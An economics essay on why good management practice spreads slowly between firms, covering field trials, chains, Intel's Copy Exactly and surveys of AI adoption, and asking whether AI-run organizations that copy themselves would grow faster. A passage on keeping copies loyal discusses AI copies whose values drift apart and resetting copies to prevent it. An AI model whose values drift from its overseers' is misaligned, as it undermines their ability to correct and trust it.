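Know-how may not spread even between coworkers at neighbouring desks. In an experiment at a US call centre, Sandvik, Saouma, Seegert and Stanton (2020, *Workplace Knowledge Flows*) randomly paired several hundred sales agents. Some pairs held short meetings where they used a worksheet to ask each other how they handled difficult calls. Others got a bonus that depended on their joint sales, which gave each agent a reason to help the other.

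Agents who held the meetings sold over 20% more on average, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Joint bonuses without the meetings raised sales only while they were on offer. This suggests that good agents were willing to share what they knew, and that their knowledge hadn't spread because nobody asked. The meetings also narrowed the gap between the best and worst agents. An AI assistant trained on the best agents' calls could spread the same knowledge without anyone having to ask, which is one reason AI tools have been tested in call centres.

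### How much of the gap better management could close

The Indian trial's 17% gain is large for a few months' work but modest next to the gap between weak and strong plants that it might help close. Hsieh and Klenow found a 90-10 ratio of about 5 for India, which is 1.61 in logs. The trial's gain is 0.157 in logs, so the consulting closed about a tenth of the gap. The comparison is rough because the ratio covers all of manufacturing and the trial covered one industry.

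The management survey's figure of a quarter is higher, as expected, since it reflects every difference in management between firms, including those that took decades to develop, while the consultants had five months. If perfect copying of management practices removed that quarter of the gap and nothing else, the US ratio would fall from 1.92 to about 1.63.

Management may explain a larger share of the productivity gap once errors in the records are removed. Bils and colleagues' correction reduced the US log gap to between 52% and 66% of its measured size. If the part due to management contains no such errors, management would explain about 38% to 48% of the remaining gap, and other causes would explain more than half.

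The trials also took place mostly in poorer countries, where gaps are wider and may last longer. *Productivity differences among firms in Latin American and the Caribbean* (Figal Garone, López Villalba and colleagues, 2020) found a 90-10 ratio of almost 7 in the region's manufacturing, though it defined industries broadly. In Chile, which had data on the same firms over time, the yearly persistence coefficient was around 0.9, implying a half-life of 6.6 years. The Indian mills lacked practices that factories elsewhere had used for decades, so the trial measured the value of catching up with ordinary good management. The trial is weak evidence about what a US firm would gain from copying the best firm in its industry.

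Better practice also spreads slowly in rich countries. The US car industry took two decades to adopt Japanese lean manufacturing, as Bloom and colleagues point out, although its managers must have known about their Japanese competitors.

The results are also harder to apply outside the trials because the consulting was free. Free consulting helped to isolate the practices' effects, since paying firms might have steered the consultants towards marketing or finance. But a firm that would accept free help from a project backed by Stanford and the World Bank might not spend $250,000 on advice it can't judge in advance. The trials therefore probably understate how hard it is for good practice to spread without subsidies.

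### Seven barriers to diffusion

Together, the trials and the theory behind them point to seven reasons why a firm may not adopt a better practice.

1. **Not knowing about it.** Many Indian mill owners had never heard of basic practices, and the call centre agents did not know what their colleagues knew. PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poorer countries, reports that managers often seem not to know how well their own firm is run.

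2. **Not believing it would pay.** This is different from ignorance, because the owner has heard of the practice and turns it down. Some of the Indian firms that refused free consulting said they did not need help with management. Others thought their quality was fine because it matched that of the firm down the road, which is a poor test if the firm down the road is also badly run.

3. **Workers or managers who would lose by it.** The Pakistani cutters stood to earn less, so they had reason to keep the die out, and they were also the people the owner relied on to judge it. AI agents have no piece rates to protect, but an AI-run organization that employs people for the physical work could meet the same resistance.

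4. **Practices that work only in combination.** Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, developed the theory of complementary practices, each of which makes the others more valuable. Suppose a bakery makes $1,000 a day. Baking small batches all day would cut that to $900, because specialist bakers would stand idle between their turns. Training every baker to do every job would cut it to $950, because the training costs money and big batches don't need it. Doing both would raise it to $1,200. An owner who tries one change at a time will give up on each of them. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) found a similar pattern on 36 steel finishing lines, where groups of new work practices went with much higher productivity and single practices made little or no difference. The Indian consultants introduced many practices together, so that trial can't show which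 ones needed each other.

5. **Trust that a contract can't create.** Gibbons and Henderson stress the role of relational contracts, which are understandings that people keep because they value the relationship, since no court could enforce them. The owner of the east bakery might promise to reward good ideas and never to punish anyone for reporting a mistake. The staff believe it because the owner has kept that promise for ten years. The west bakery's owner can copy the wording in an afternoon and still hear no ideas. In the Indian mills the missing trust ran the other way, from owners towards managers, and it limited how many plants a good firm could run.

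6. **Losing the practice when people leave.** When Bloom and colleagues asked why mills had dropped practices, turnover among managers was one of the most common answers, along with directors' lack of time. Syverson lists as an open question whether following "the cookbook" is enough, or whether a firm also needs managers with the right skills. The Indian evidence suggests that a cookbook can raise productivity for a while, but that somebody has to keep using it. An AI-run organization would not lose know-how when a manager resigned, so this is the barrier that copying software would most directly remove.

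7. **Weak competition.** Competition can raise productivity by moving customers to better firms, and by frightening the others into improving. PEDL therefore advises governments not to protect inefficient firms or put up barriers to new ones. In the Indian mills, neither kind of pressure was strong. A typical firm had about $13 million in assets, which made it expensive for new rivals to enter, and the well-run firms stopped expanding when they ran out of relatives.

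## Chains, franchises and copied plants: firms that did reproduce themselves

Unlike the Indian mills, restaurant chains open hundreds of branches that work in much the same way, under managers the owners have never met. Their record suggests how fast a firm can grow once it has learned to copy itself, and what else slows its growth.

### New shops in place of old ones

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all of the growth in US retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. On balance, stores that stayed open contributed almost nothing.

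Suppose a town has ten equally large shops. Eight sell $100 of goods per hour worked and two sell $60, so the average is $92. If the two weak shops close and two new ones open that sell $110, the average rises about 11%, to $102, although none of the eight surviving shops has improved. This gain comes from reallocation and doesn't require diffusion.

The result has two limits as evidence about copying. It concerns output per hour, so part of the gain may come from bigger stores with more equipment. The new stores may also include independent shops' first locations as well as new branches of chains, and only the branches are copies.

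### Chains that spread from city to city

In *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023) used census files covering 445 industries from 1977 to 2013, which link each establishment (a single workplace, such as a shop) to the firm that owns it. The number of establishments per firm rose by about 10% in the median industry and by about 50% in the fifth of industries where it grew most. The average rise was about 24% in retail but only 2% in manufacturing, where a firm can ship its goods from one big plant. The largest firms drove the increase, and they grew entirely by adding sites, since their average site shrank.

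The economists think that information technology made this possible by giving firms tools that have a high fixed cost but help every branch. Suppose scheduling software costs a chain $1 million a year and saves each shop $20,000. A chain with 20 shops would lose $600,000 a year, while a chain with 200 would gain $3 million. The biggest chains therefore have the most reason to buy such tools, which make it profitable for them to open in more towns. In line with this, industries where firms added more sites also added more staff in headquarters and research.

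The Cheesecake Factory, a chain of sit-down restaurants, is one example. Its cooks develop new dishes in a central kitchen in California and work out how to make each one reproducible. They teach the recipes to the kitchen managers of all the restaurants, who go home and teach their own cooks. Seven weeks after the managers arrive in California, the dishes are on the menu everywhere.

The chain grew from 61 restaurants in 2003 to 214 in 2018. Headquarters staff grew from 140 to 450, but their share of all employees rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. This is just one part of the coordination share, because restaurant managers coordinate too. Chains can probably limit coordination more easily than most large organizations as they grow, because one restaurant rarely needs anything from another.

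Franchising, in which a local owner pays to use a chain's brand and methods, also helps with the trust problem that held back the Indian mills. The owner keeps much of the profit, so they have reason to run the place well and not steal from it. In Princeton SPIA's *New Industrial Revolution Sparked by Technology Gives Power to Service, Retail, Wholesale*, Rossi-Hansberg says that McDonald's was a precedent for this kind of growth, but that most services could not follow until the information technology revolution.

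Official price statistics miss part of what this copying added to the economy, because they track shops that already exist and leave out what customers gain when a better shop opens nearby. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg inferred that gain from the sales that existing shops lost. They divided the percentage fall in those shops' share of sales by σ − 1, where σ measures how readily customers switch between similar sellers. With σ = 3, which they assumed, a 10% fall over five years means an unmeasured gain of 5%, or about 1% a year.

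By this method, missing growth averaged 0.5% a year between 1977 and 2012. That compounds to about 19% over 35 years, but it is a modest addition to growth in any one year. The figure also depends on the assumption about customers. If σ were 5, the gain from new shops in existing industries would be half as large.

A rising number of sites doesn't prove that the copies work as well as the original. The economists' other main example is Steward Health Care, which a private equity fund created in 2010 by buying six hospitals in Boston. Steward planned to write down best practice and apply it everywhere, and staff in one remote centre monitored intensive-care patients in all its hospitals. It had 38 hospitals by 2019 and filed for bankruptcy in 2024.

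### American firms and their computers in Britain

Firms have also carried less visible things than recipes to new places. After 1995, productivity growth sped up in US industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, but not in the same industries in Europe, where firms could buy the same computers at similar prices. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) studied American-owned workplaces in Britain to find out whether the advantage came from being in America or from being run by an American firm.

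"Americans Do IT Better" used official records on more than 11,000 British establishments from 1995 to 2003. In industries that used computers heavily, 10% more computing capital per worker was associated with about 0.5% more output at American-owned establishments, holding other inputs constant, and about 0.1% more at establishments with British or other foreign owners. The comparison follows the same establishments over time, so permanent differences between sites can't explain the gap. In the remaining industries, the owner's nationality made no significant difference.

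Takeovers are the best evidence here that firms can transfer a way of working. Workplaces got more out of their computers after an American multinational bought them, but not after a non-American multinational did. The records aren't enough to fully rule out that American buyers were better at picking workplaces that were about to improve.

In a second dataset covering seven European countries, Bloom and colleagues traced most of the American advantage in using computers to how firms hired, promoted, rewarded and fired people. They calculated that this advantage could account for about half of the US lead over Europe in productivity growth during the period. Access to the same technology was not enough to close the gap, but owners could transfer at least some of the missing practices.

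### A car plant where know-how outlived the shift

An organization is easier to copy if its know-how is stored outside its workers' heads. Syverson, Steven Levitt and John List studied this using detailed records from one assembly plant of a major carmaker. Defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks of production. The plant then started a second shift with different workers.

The second shift began with fewer defects per car than the first shift had at that point. If the first shift's workers had carried the lessons in their heads, the second shift should have begun with many defects and learned everything again. The same steps on the line tended to cause trouble on both shifts, although different people carried them out, and absenteeism had little effect on quality. The economists concluded that much of what workers learned soon became part of the plant's equipment and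 routines, or its organization capital.

For example, a worker might notice that a door seal goes in crooked because a clamp sits too far to the left. Once somebody moves the clamp, everyone who works there gets the seal right, even if they never heard about the problem.

This supports the case for copying. Know-how of this kind remains when staff leave, whereas the Indian mills often dropped good practices after a change of managers. A firm can also, in principle, describe a clamp's position and a checking routine and reproduce them elsewhere, which is much harder to do with a veteran worker's instinct. But the second shift worked on the same line with the same machines, so the study doesn't show what would have happened in a second plant.

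Evidence from chip making suggests that firms can lose knowledge when they copy a process from one plant to another. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some of what engineers learn while developing a new process at one plant is specific to that plant, and that the firm effectively loses this knowledge when it moves the process.

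### Why good practice sticks inside a company

In a 1996 study, the management scholar Gabriel Szulanski examined 122 attempts to transfer a good practice within eight companies. The receiving unit often lacked the background to use the practice, nobody was sure exactly why it worked, and the two units found it hard to deal with each other. Szulanski found that these were bigger obstacles than unwillingness to share or learn, which managers tend to blame when transfers fail.

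A firm that isn't sure why a site works has reason to copy all of it. Winter and Szulanski argued that a firm should choose one working site as its template, reproduce it closely, and adapt the copy to local conditions only after it performs well. If an owner makes changes from the first day and the copy performs badly, the owner can't tell which change caused the problem.

Intel, the chip maker, followed a very strict version of this rule. Craig Barrett, who ran its manufacturing, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that Intel had six plants nominally using the same technology, but each had its own equipment and recipes, and moving a product between them was nearly impossible. The plant managers did not want to give up control. When Barrett told 21 senior manufacturing executives that all plants would become identical, one asked whether they could vote. Barrett agreed but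 said he had 22 votes, enough to overrule them.

Around 1991, Intel introduced a method it named Copy Exactly. Under it, every plant that makes chips in volume uses the same machines and recipe as the plant that developed the process. Barrett said even the paint and floor tiles match. Engineers may change the recipe only after the new plant reaches a high yield, which is the share of its chips that work.

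The rule has drawbacks. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) quotes an equipment seller who complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business", because a new plant had to buy the machines that the development plant had used. Intel's engineers also disliked the ban on local tuning.

A copied plant can start at roughly the yield the development plant has reached. Suppose the development plant spends $10 on each chip and 80% of its chips work, so each working chip costs $12.50. A second plant with newer machines spends $9 on each chip, but only half its chips work until the engineers have learned to run the machines, so each working chip costs $18 at first.

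Terwiesch and Xu turned this trade-off into a model. A plant's knowledge at any moment is

K = K₀ + a × (learning effort so far) − b × (recipe changes so far)

where K₀ is what the plant knew at the start, a is how easily it learns, and b is how much each change disrupts what it has learned. Yield rises with K, while a better recipe lowers the cost of each chip. They compare it to learning the piano, where someone who moves on to a harder piece sounds worse for a while. In their numerical example, a plant that starts with little knowledge should make no changes at all for some time, even if changes are free. The freeze pays most when the process is delicate and hard to learn, demand is growing fast and the product will soon be obsolete.

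In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998), an Intel engineer, blames uncontrolled engineering changes for limiting output when an earlier generation of chips moved into Intel's factories, and credits Copy Exactly with higher output in three later generations. This is decent evidence that the method worked, but everyone who reports it had some tie to Intel (Intel's charitable foundation partly funded Terwiesch and Xu's work), and it compares Intel only with its own past. By Barrett's account, Intel had already improved dramatically by 1990, after training the whole company in statistical quality control. Later, Intel had trouble with yields on a new version of its Pentium chip, and its rival AMD gained customers.

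Most other chip makers knew about Copy Exactly and chose not to use it, according to Terwiesch and Xu. They may have been right, since in the model, plants that already understand their process do better with more frequent changes. Another possible reason is that a method for copying may itself be hard to pass from one firm to another.

### How long the chains took, and what held them back

Copying worked best where the task was the same everywhere and the firm had built the method into recipes, software or machines. The firm also had to be free to enter new markets. US law restricted banking across state lines until 1994, so even a bank with an excellent manual could not freely open branches nationwide. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg left commercial banks out of their data for this reason.

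Even under good conditions, chains and hospital groups took decades to spread. The Cheesecake Factory added about 9% more restaurants a year from 2003 to 2018, a rate that doubles a chain in roughly eight years. Walmart opened its first store in 1962 and reached all 50 states only in 1995. Hospitals in groups employed 15% of US hospital workers in 1977 and 62% in 2013.

The Cheesecake Factory needed seven weeks to teach a new dish to all its restaurants, but 15 years to open 153 more. This is some evidence against the idea that good firms grow slowly mainly because know-how is hard to copy. Perfect copying would shorten the seven weeks. It might also shorten the 15 years if a shortage of trained managers caused part of the delay, but a chain also has to find sites, raise money and build.

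Customer demand also limited the chains. Between 1977 and 2013 the top firms increased their share of jobs mainly in small and mid-sized cities, while their share in the very largest cities did not change. They rarely became the dominant firm in the places they entered. The largest firm's share of jobs in a typical local industry fell by about 20% in the biggest cities and 35% in the smallest, because the newcomers took business from local leaders.

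Syverson, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger found a similar limit among makers of near-identical goods such as cardboard boxes and white bread. New plants were slightly more efficient than established ones, yet sold only a fraction as much and caught up slowly. They had to invest in winning customers. Belonging to an established firm gave a new plant more customers when it opened, but its sales did not grow faster after that.

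## The argument that AI-run organizations can copy themselves

A restaurant chain has to find and train a manager for each new branch, but an AI-run chain could copy the manager as easily as the recipe. Several writers expect this to speed up expansion, and they think it could also let organizations evolve, with each generation keeping the best features of the last and adding to them.

### Why companies don't evolve

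In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that companies resemble their "parents" too loosely to evolve. DNA, by comparison, makes about one copying error per 100 million letters per generation. In his example, a gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and DNA is stable enough for the gene to spread and for another to build on it. A company's character depends heavily on its top managers, who can't be copied. Its spin-offs resemble it somewhat, their spin-offs resemble it less, and after a few generations little remains. Yudkowsky concluded that people design the complicated features of companies, and that bankruptcy does little more than remove some of the failures.

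The essayist Gwern Branwen reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication, and companies have only the first two. If they could replicate, Branwen argued, the descendants of one superb company from fifty years ago might by now run every industry. Instead, a large company's new division may be nothing like its parent.

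Branwen's claim is too strong. Restaurant chains, retail chains and Intel's chip factories did reproduce much of what made the original successful, although it took them a long time and they managed it only for some kinds of work. It is more accurate to say that new units inherit only part of a good firm's advantage.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price found a way to split any change in a population's average into two parts. Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, applies it to the productivity of firms. In words:

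Change in average productivity = selection effect + innovation effect

In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a firm's log productivity, and w is the number of units in the next generation that descend from each unit the firm has today. Δz is the log productivity of those descendants minus the firm's own, and a bar marks an average. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when more productive firms leave more descendants per unit. E is the average over all firms, weighted by size. The innovation effect covers imitation and learning as well as invention, and it is negative when firms fail to pass on what they know. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to make predictions without values for its terms.

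Suppose log productivity in an industry follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.254, which matches the gap Syverson found between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles in US manufacturing. The top tenth of firms then averages 0.446 above the industry mean. Suppose also that every unit in the next generation descends from one of these top firms. These firms leave ten units for every one they have today, so their w is 10. All other firms have a w of 0, and the average w is 1.

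The selection effect is 0.1 × 10 × 0.446 = 0.446. If new units inherit only 20% of their parent's edge, the innovation effect is −0.8 × 0.446 = −0.357. The total is then 0.089, so the next generation is about 9% more productive. If new units inherit the whole edge, the innovation effect is zero and the next generation is about 56% more productive.

These gains could take a long time to arrive, because the best firms would have to grow tenfold. At the Cheesecake Factory's growth rate of 9% a year, that would take about 27 years. Over that period, the 56% gain would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to the industry's productivity growth, and the 9% gain would add about 0.3. An organization made only of software could grow much faster, since its owner would need only computers and customers, while a bakery would still need ovens.

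Accurate copying matters even more over several generations. The table below shows average productivity as a multiple of the industry's starting level. It assumes that productivity varies as much within each new generation as it did in the first, that only the top tenth of each generation is copied, and that any advantage the new units don't inherit disappears.

| Share of the edge that new units inherit | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | Ceiling |
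|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 1.49 | 2.14 | 5.2 | 55 |
| 100% | 1.56 | 2.44 | 9.3 | none |

With 20% inheritance, progress almost stops after two generations because each generation loses about as much as selection adds. This calculation illustrates Yudkowsky's point. It is also the best argument for taking AI-run organizations seriously, since nearly perfect copying would increase the first generation's gain and let later generations keep adding to it.

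But the bottom row assumes that firms keep differing in productivity, and perfect copying removes those differences. If all units descend from the top tenth without any errors, the standard deviation falls from 0.254 to about 0.10 in one generation, and further rounds of selection fill the industry with copies of its single best firm. In an industry of 1,000 firms, that firm would be about 2.3 times as productive as the initial average. After that, productivity rises only if somebody has new ideas, because copying just spreads existing ones. Yudkowsky made a similar observation about tiny self-copying machines, which would hardly evolve if their makers ensured that every copy was identical.

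The one-time gain is probably also smaller than 56%. Bils and colleagues' correction for errors in business records would lower it to between 26% and 34%. Some of what remains comes from advantages such as a good site or loyal customers, which copies of a manager would not inherit. If new units inherited only the quarter of the uncorrected gap that survey researchers attribute to management, the gain would be about 12%.

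### What copying could do for an organization

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is about software copies of human brains, called emulations, rather than AI agents. People work best when they are rested and focused, so the owner of an emulation could save it in that state, load a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might give a one-time, severalfold increase in output on tasks that take less than an hour.

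Larger gains could come from experiments in which an owner trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways, tests them all, and uses the best as the template for the next generation. This partly solves the problem that exact copies don't vary, because the owner creates differences on purpose. Saving copies at their best matters less for AI agents, which don't need sleep, but the experiments would work just as well.

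The method works best if copies accept being deleted. Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and thought such groups could dominate an unregulated market. Suppose an hour of computer time costs $10, and an ordinary emulation earns $10 an hour. If a superorganism's members earn $11 an hour, it can offer $10.50 an hour for the computers, and ordinary emulations can no longer afford to run.

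Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu's essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies similar reasoning to a company in which AI does every job. Patel's main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't directly oversee some 200,000 employees, so he relies on reports that other people have filtered. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, follow every product closely, and send what they learn to a central version, which would merge it. The company could also copy a whole team that works well together, including know-how that no single member has. It could use far more computing power for its most important decisions than for routine ones. Patel thinks spending $100 billion a year on the AI chief executive could be worthwhile.

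Patel also expects such firms to be larger. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work through the market. If copies of one AI can communicate with almost no loss of information, more work becomes cheaper to do inside the firm than to buy from outside.

Patel was only 25% sure of the essay's argument, which also assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can do. Such AI does not exist yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel described current systems as worse than humans at almost everything, although they can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Erdil, who helped develop the essay on automated firms, is more cautious.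 In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### Combining what the copies learn

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He objected, among other things, that an organization built from short-lived copies of one mind would innovate less, because copies that do different jobs adapt differently and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into a single mind.

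For example, suppose one copy of an AI bakery manager has spent a year ordering supplies and another has spent a year handling complaints. Each now scores 9 out of 10 at its own job and 5 at the other's. If the best single version the owner can make scores 7 at both, two specialists will do better than two copies of it. The owner can keep the specialists, but they are no longer identical, so the organization loses some of the easy coordination that copying was supposed to bring.

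Patel's essay partly answers Hanson's objection by suggesting that the central AI could learn from its copies through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to the model's weights. Patel compares this to Tesla's self-driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. But those drivers all do the same job, and the objection is about copies that do different jobs.

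Patel himself later gave an example of how hard local knowledge is to collect. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that the training would have to fit how a particular lab prepares its slides, and that building a separate training process for every such task isn't worthwhile. Humans pick up such skills on the job, but he saw no reliable and efficient way for AI to do the same. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

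Patel's more recent forecast implies a shorter time than that. Even so, an AI manager copied to a second bakery would not know how that bakery's oven behaves. The chip engineers Hatch and Mowery studied lost this kind of knowledge when they moved a process between plants.

### Keeping the copies loyal

Patel wrote that an AI company would have no "principal-agent problem", meaning that no employee would pursue goals other than the company's. Copies do start with the same goals, but that helps the owner only if the original had the right goals. If a company makes a thousand copies of a manager who cares too much about this month's sales, the copies will all start with the same fault.

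Hanson doubted that copies would stay aligned with each other. Families and small teams often share values much more strongly than nations do. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may also develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

Shulman had suggested a way to prevent this. The owner would test a version thoroughly, save it, and replace each working copy with a fresh one after a short time, before its values could change. But replacing a copy also erases whatever it has learned. If the owner resets the bakery manager every night, it stays loyal but can't learn that the café next door cancels its order when it rains. Written notes would save some of this knowledge, but the fresh copy would have to trust notes written by a copy whose values might already have drifted. Reliably merging the useful lessons into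 the saved version would remove most of the conflict between loyalty and learning, so Shulman's solution depends on the same unsolved problem as Patel's.

Hanson also thought that most of the benefits didn't require shared values, because ordinary contracts and property rights could provide them more cheaply. Copies could even agree to the terms of their work before the owner creates them. Hanson did accept a smaller version of Shulman's claim. Once a business has paid to train one excellent worker, everyone who does that range of tasks will be a copy of that worker, and the copies will find it a little easier to cooperate. Hanson expected this to make organizations somewhat larger, but saw no reason for them to grow to the scale of a whole economy.

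### Profit as an outside test

Branwen's explanation of why companies can't be judged entirely from within also applies to AI-run organizations. A company makes millions of decisions, and bankruptcy reflects all of them at once without showing which ones were to blame. Managers therefore use quicker measures, such as the number of daily users. They can learn much faster from these, but the measures may be wrong, and if they are, the company's profits eventually suffer.

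DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a similar arrangement to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. Within each match, the agents learned from points for actions such as taking flags. Across matches, the researchers replaced losing agents with altered versions of winning ones. Training on points alone could have produced agents that scored well but lost, and training on wins alone would have been very slow.

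Patel accepts this argument and uses it to explain why automation need not end in a single giant firm. An organization that does everything internally has less contact with market prices, so its plans can drift from what customers want without anyone noticing. He suggests that a large AI firm might recreate competition by giving more money and computing power to the departments that perform best, but the firm would still need an outside measure of performance.

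Copying an organization makes one kind of real-world test much faster. Suppose daily sales at any bakery vary randomly by about 20%, and the owner wants to know whether a new display raises sales by 1%. With two otherwise identical shops, one with the display and one without, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about 3,200 days. With 100 shops, half of them with the display, it takes 64 days. Identical AI managers would improve the comparison by removing differences in management between shops. But human-run chains can run the same test, and it doesn't work for decisions a company makes only once, such as whether to sell the shops and move online.

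More copies also don't make customers decide faster. An AI-run organization could produce a thousand plans overnight and still have to wait months to learn whether customers liked the one it chose.

### Rivals with the same agents

In the Price equation, an AI manager that every bakery can rent adds nothing to the selection effect, because it creates no differences between firms.

Renting might also make it easier for rivals to catch up. Patel argued in December 2025 that companies would adopt AI workers quickly, because a capable one could read all of a company's files in minutes and an employer could choose a version that had already proved itself instead of hiring someone untested. Quick adoption would help productivity but make it harder for an early adopter to stay ahead.

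The developers of the models might keep more of the gain than the firms that rent them. If only one developer sold an agent that saves a bakery $50,000 a year, that developer could charge nearly all of that. Competition between developers would lower the price, and according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, each leading lab quickly reproduces what the others achieve. But the labs' control of computing power is growing. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcast in 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

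A firm could also develop better agents and refuse to rent them out. Shulman noted that anyone who pays for expensive experiments has to limit copying to recover the cost, since unlimited copies would drive down the price of their own work. A superorganism could limit its own copying without patents or courts. A superior AI-run organization might therefore earn the most by making fewer copies than it could, which would slow its growth and its effect on the economy.

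### Which barriers copying would remove

The management experiments suggested seven reasons why good practice spreads slowly. Copying affects them very differently.

| Barrier to diffusion | Effect of copying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not knowing about a practice | Weakens | A discovery in one unit can reach every other unit at once, but copies know nothing about what rivals do |
| 2. Not believing it would pay | Mostly leaves | Copies share the same mistaken belief, though an owner with many units can test it cheaply |
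| 3. Workers or managers who would lose by it | Weakens | Agents have no piece rates to protect, but human staff still do |
| 4. Practices that work only in combination | Removes within the software | An owner can copy a whole set of practices together, but still has to find it and match it with the right machines and staff |
| 5. Trust that a contract can't create | Weakens | Managers with the same tested goals need fewer promises from each other, but owners, staff and customers still have to trust them |
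| 6. Losing the practice when people leave | Removes | A saved version doesn't resign, though the owner must keep access to the model |
| 7. Weak competition | Leaves | Tariffs, licences and local monopolies protect an AI-run firm as well as any other |

Copying has the clearest advantage against barrier 6, but overcoming barrier 5 could be just as important for growth. The Indian owners who ran out of relatives to manage their plants could have run more of them with copies of one trusted manager. But shareholders may find it harder to trust a company's top management. Patel expects the information gap between them to widen, because an AI management would know everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

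However, the economists who ran the Indian trial thought the mills hadn't improved mainly because they lacked information, and copying weakens that barrier without removing it. If an AI manager had no information about stock targets, it could open a hundred identical mills without them. An AI manager would probably have that information, because stock targets are in the management books that developers train it on. But that advantage comes from the model's general knowledge, so a rival could get it by renting the same model.

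How long an AI-run organization could stay ahead therefore depends on who its rivals are. Human-run firms would still face all seven barriers, and the gap could widen as the AI-run organization spread its methods through its own units. Other AI-run organizations could copy themselves just as well and could probably rent agents of similar skill, but they would lack the leader's sales records and its way of organizing agents, and they might not know which of these mattered. The leader could keep its advantage over them for roughly as long as it kept that information to itself.

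## Surveys and usage records: is AI widening or narrowing the gaps between firms

A bakery that gets ahead by renting a good AI manager stays ahead until its rivals rent one too and learn to use it equally well. Surveys and usage records show how quickly firms adopt a technology that anyone can buy and whether the first to use it are increasing their lead, though nearly all the firms they cover still have human managers.

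Firms that use AI are, on average, more productive than firms that don't. AI may have raised their productivity, or firms that were already productive may have adopted it sooner, which economists call selection. Suppose the east bakery, which is 25% more productive than the west bakery, buys an AI tool for ordering flour that turns out to be useless. A survey a year later would still show the bakery with AI 25% ahead. AI widens the gap between firms only if it raises productivity more at firms that were already ahead.

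### How far AI has spread

Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses, in a survey that runs every two weeks, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The question covered only AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025, when the Bureau widened it to any business function and the figure increased to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that under the new wording the share for all US businesses grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026.

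Large businesses use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four and 21.1% of those with five to nine. In September 2025, under an earlier wording of the question, the rates for different sizes ranged from about 7% to 13%. The highest rate was about twice the lowest both times, so the gap has widened in percentage points, but small firms are adopting AI at a similar proportional pace. The next figures may not be comparable, because an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question from 19 October 2026.

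Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed extra survey questions the US Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. In information, professional services and finance, 50–60% of very large firms used it. But 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, sometimes when the firm had not adopted it.

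Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia at about the same time and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank and covers only the past two weeks, which probably explains much of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. The executives they surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

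### The firms that adopt AI first

Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors, linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, to the finances of US public companies. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 for the median non-adopter. Even within an industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt.

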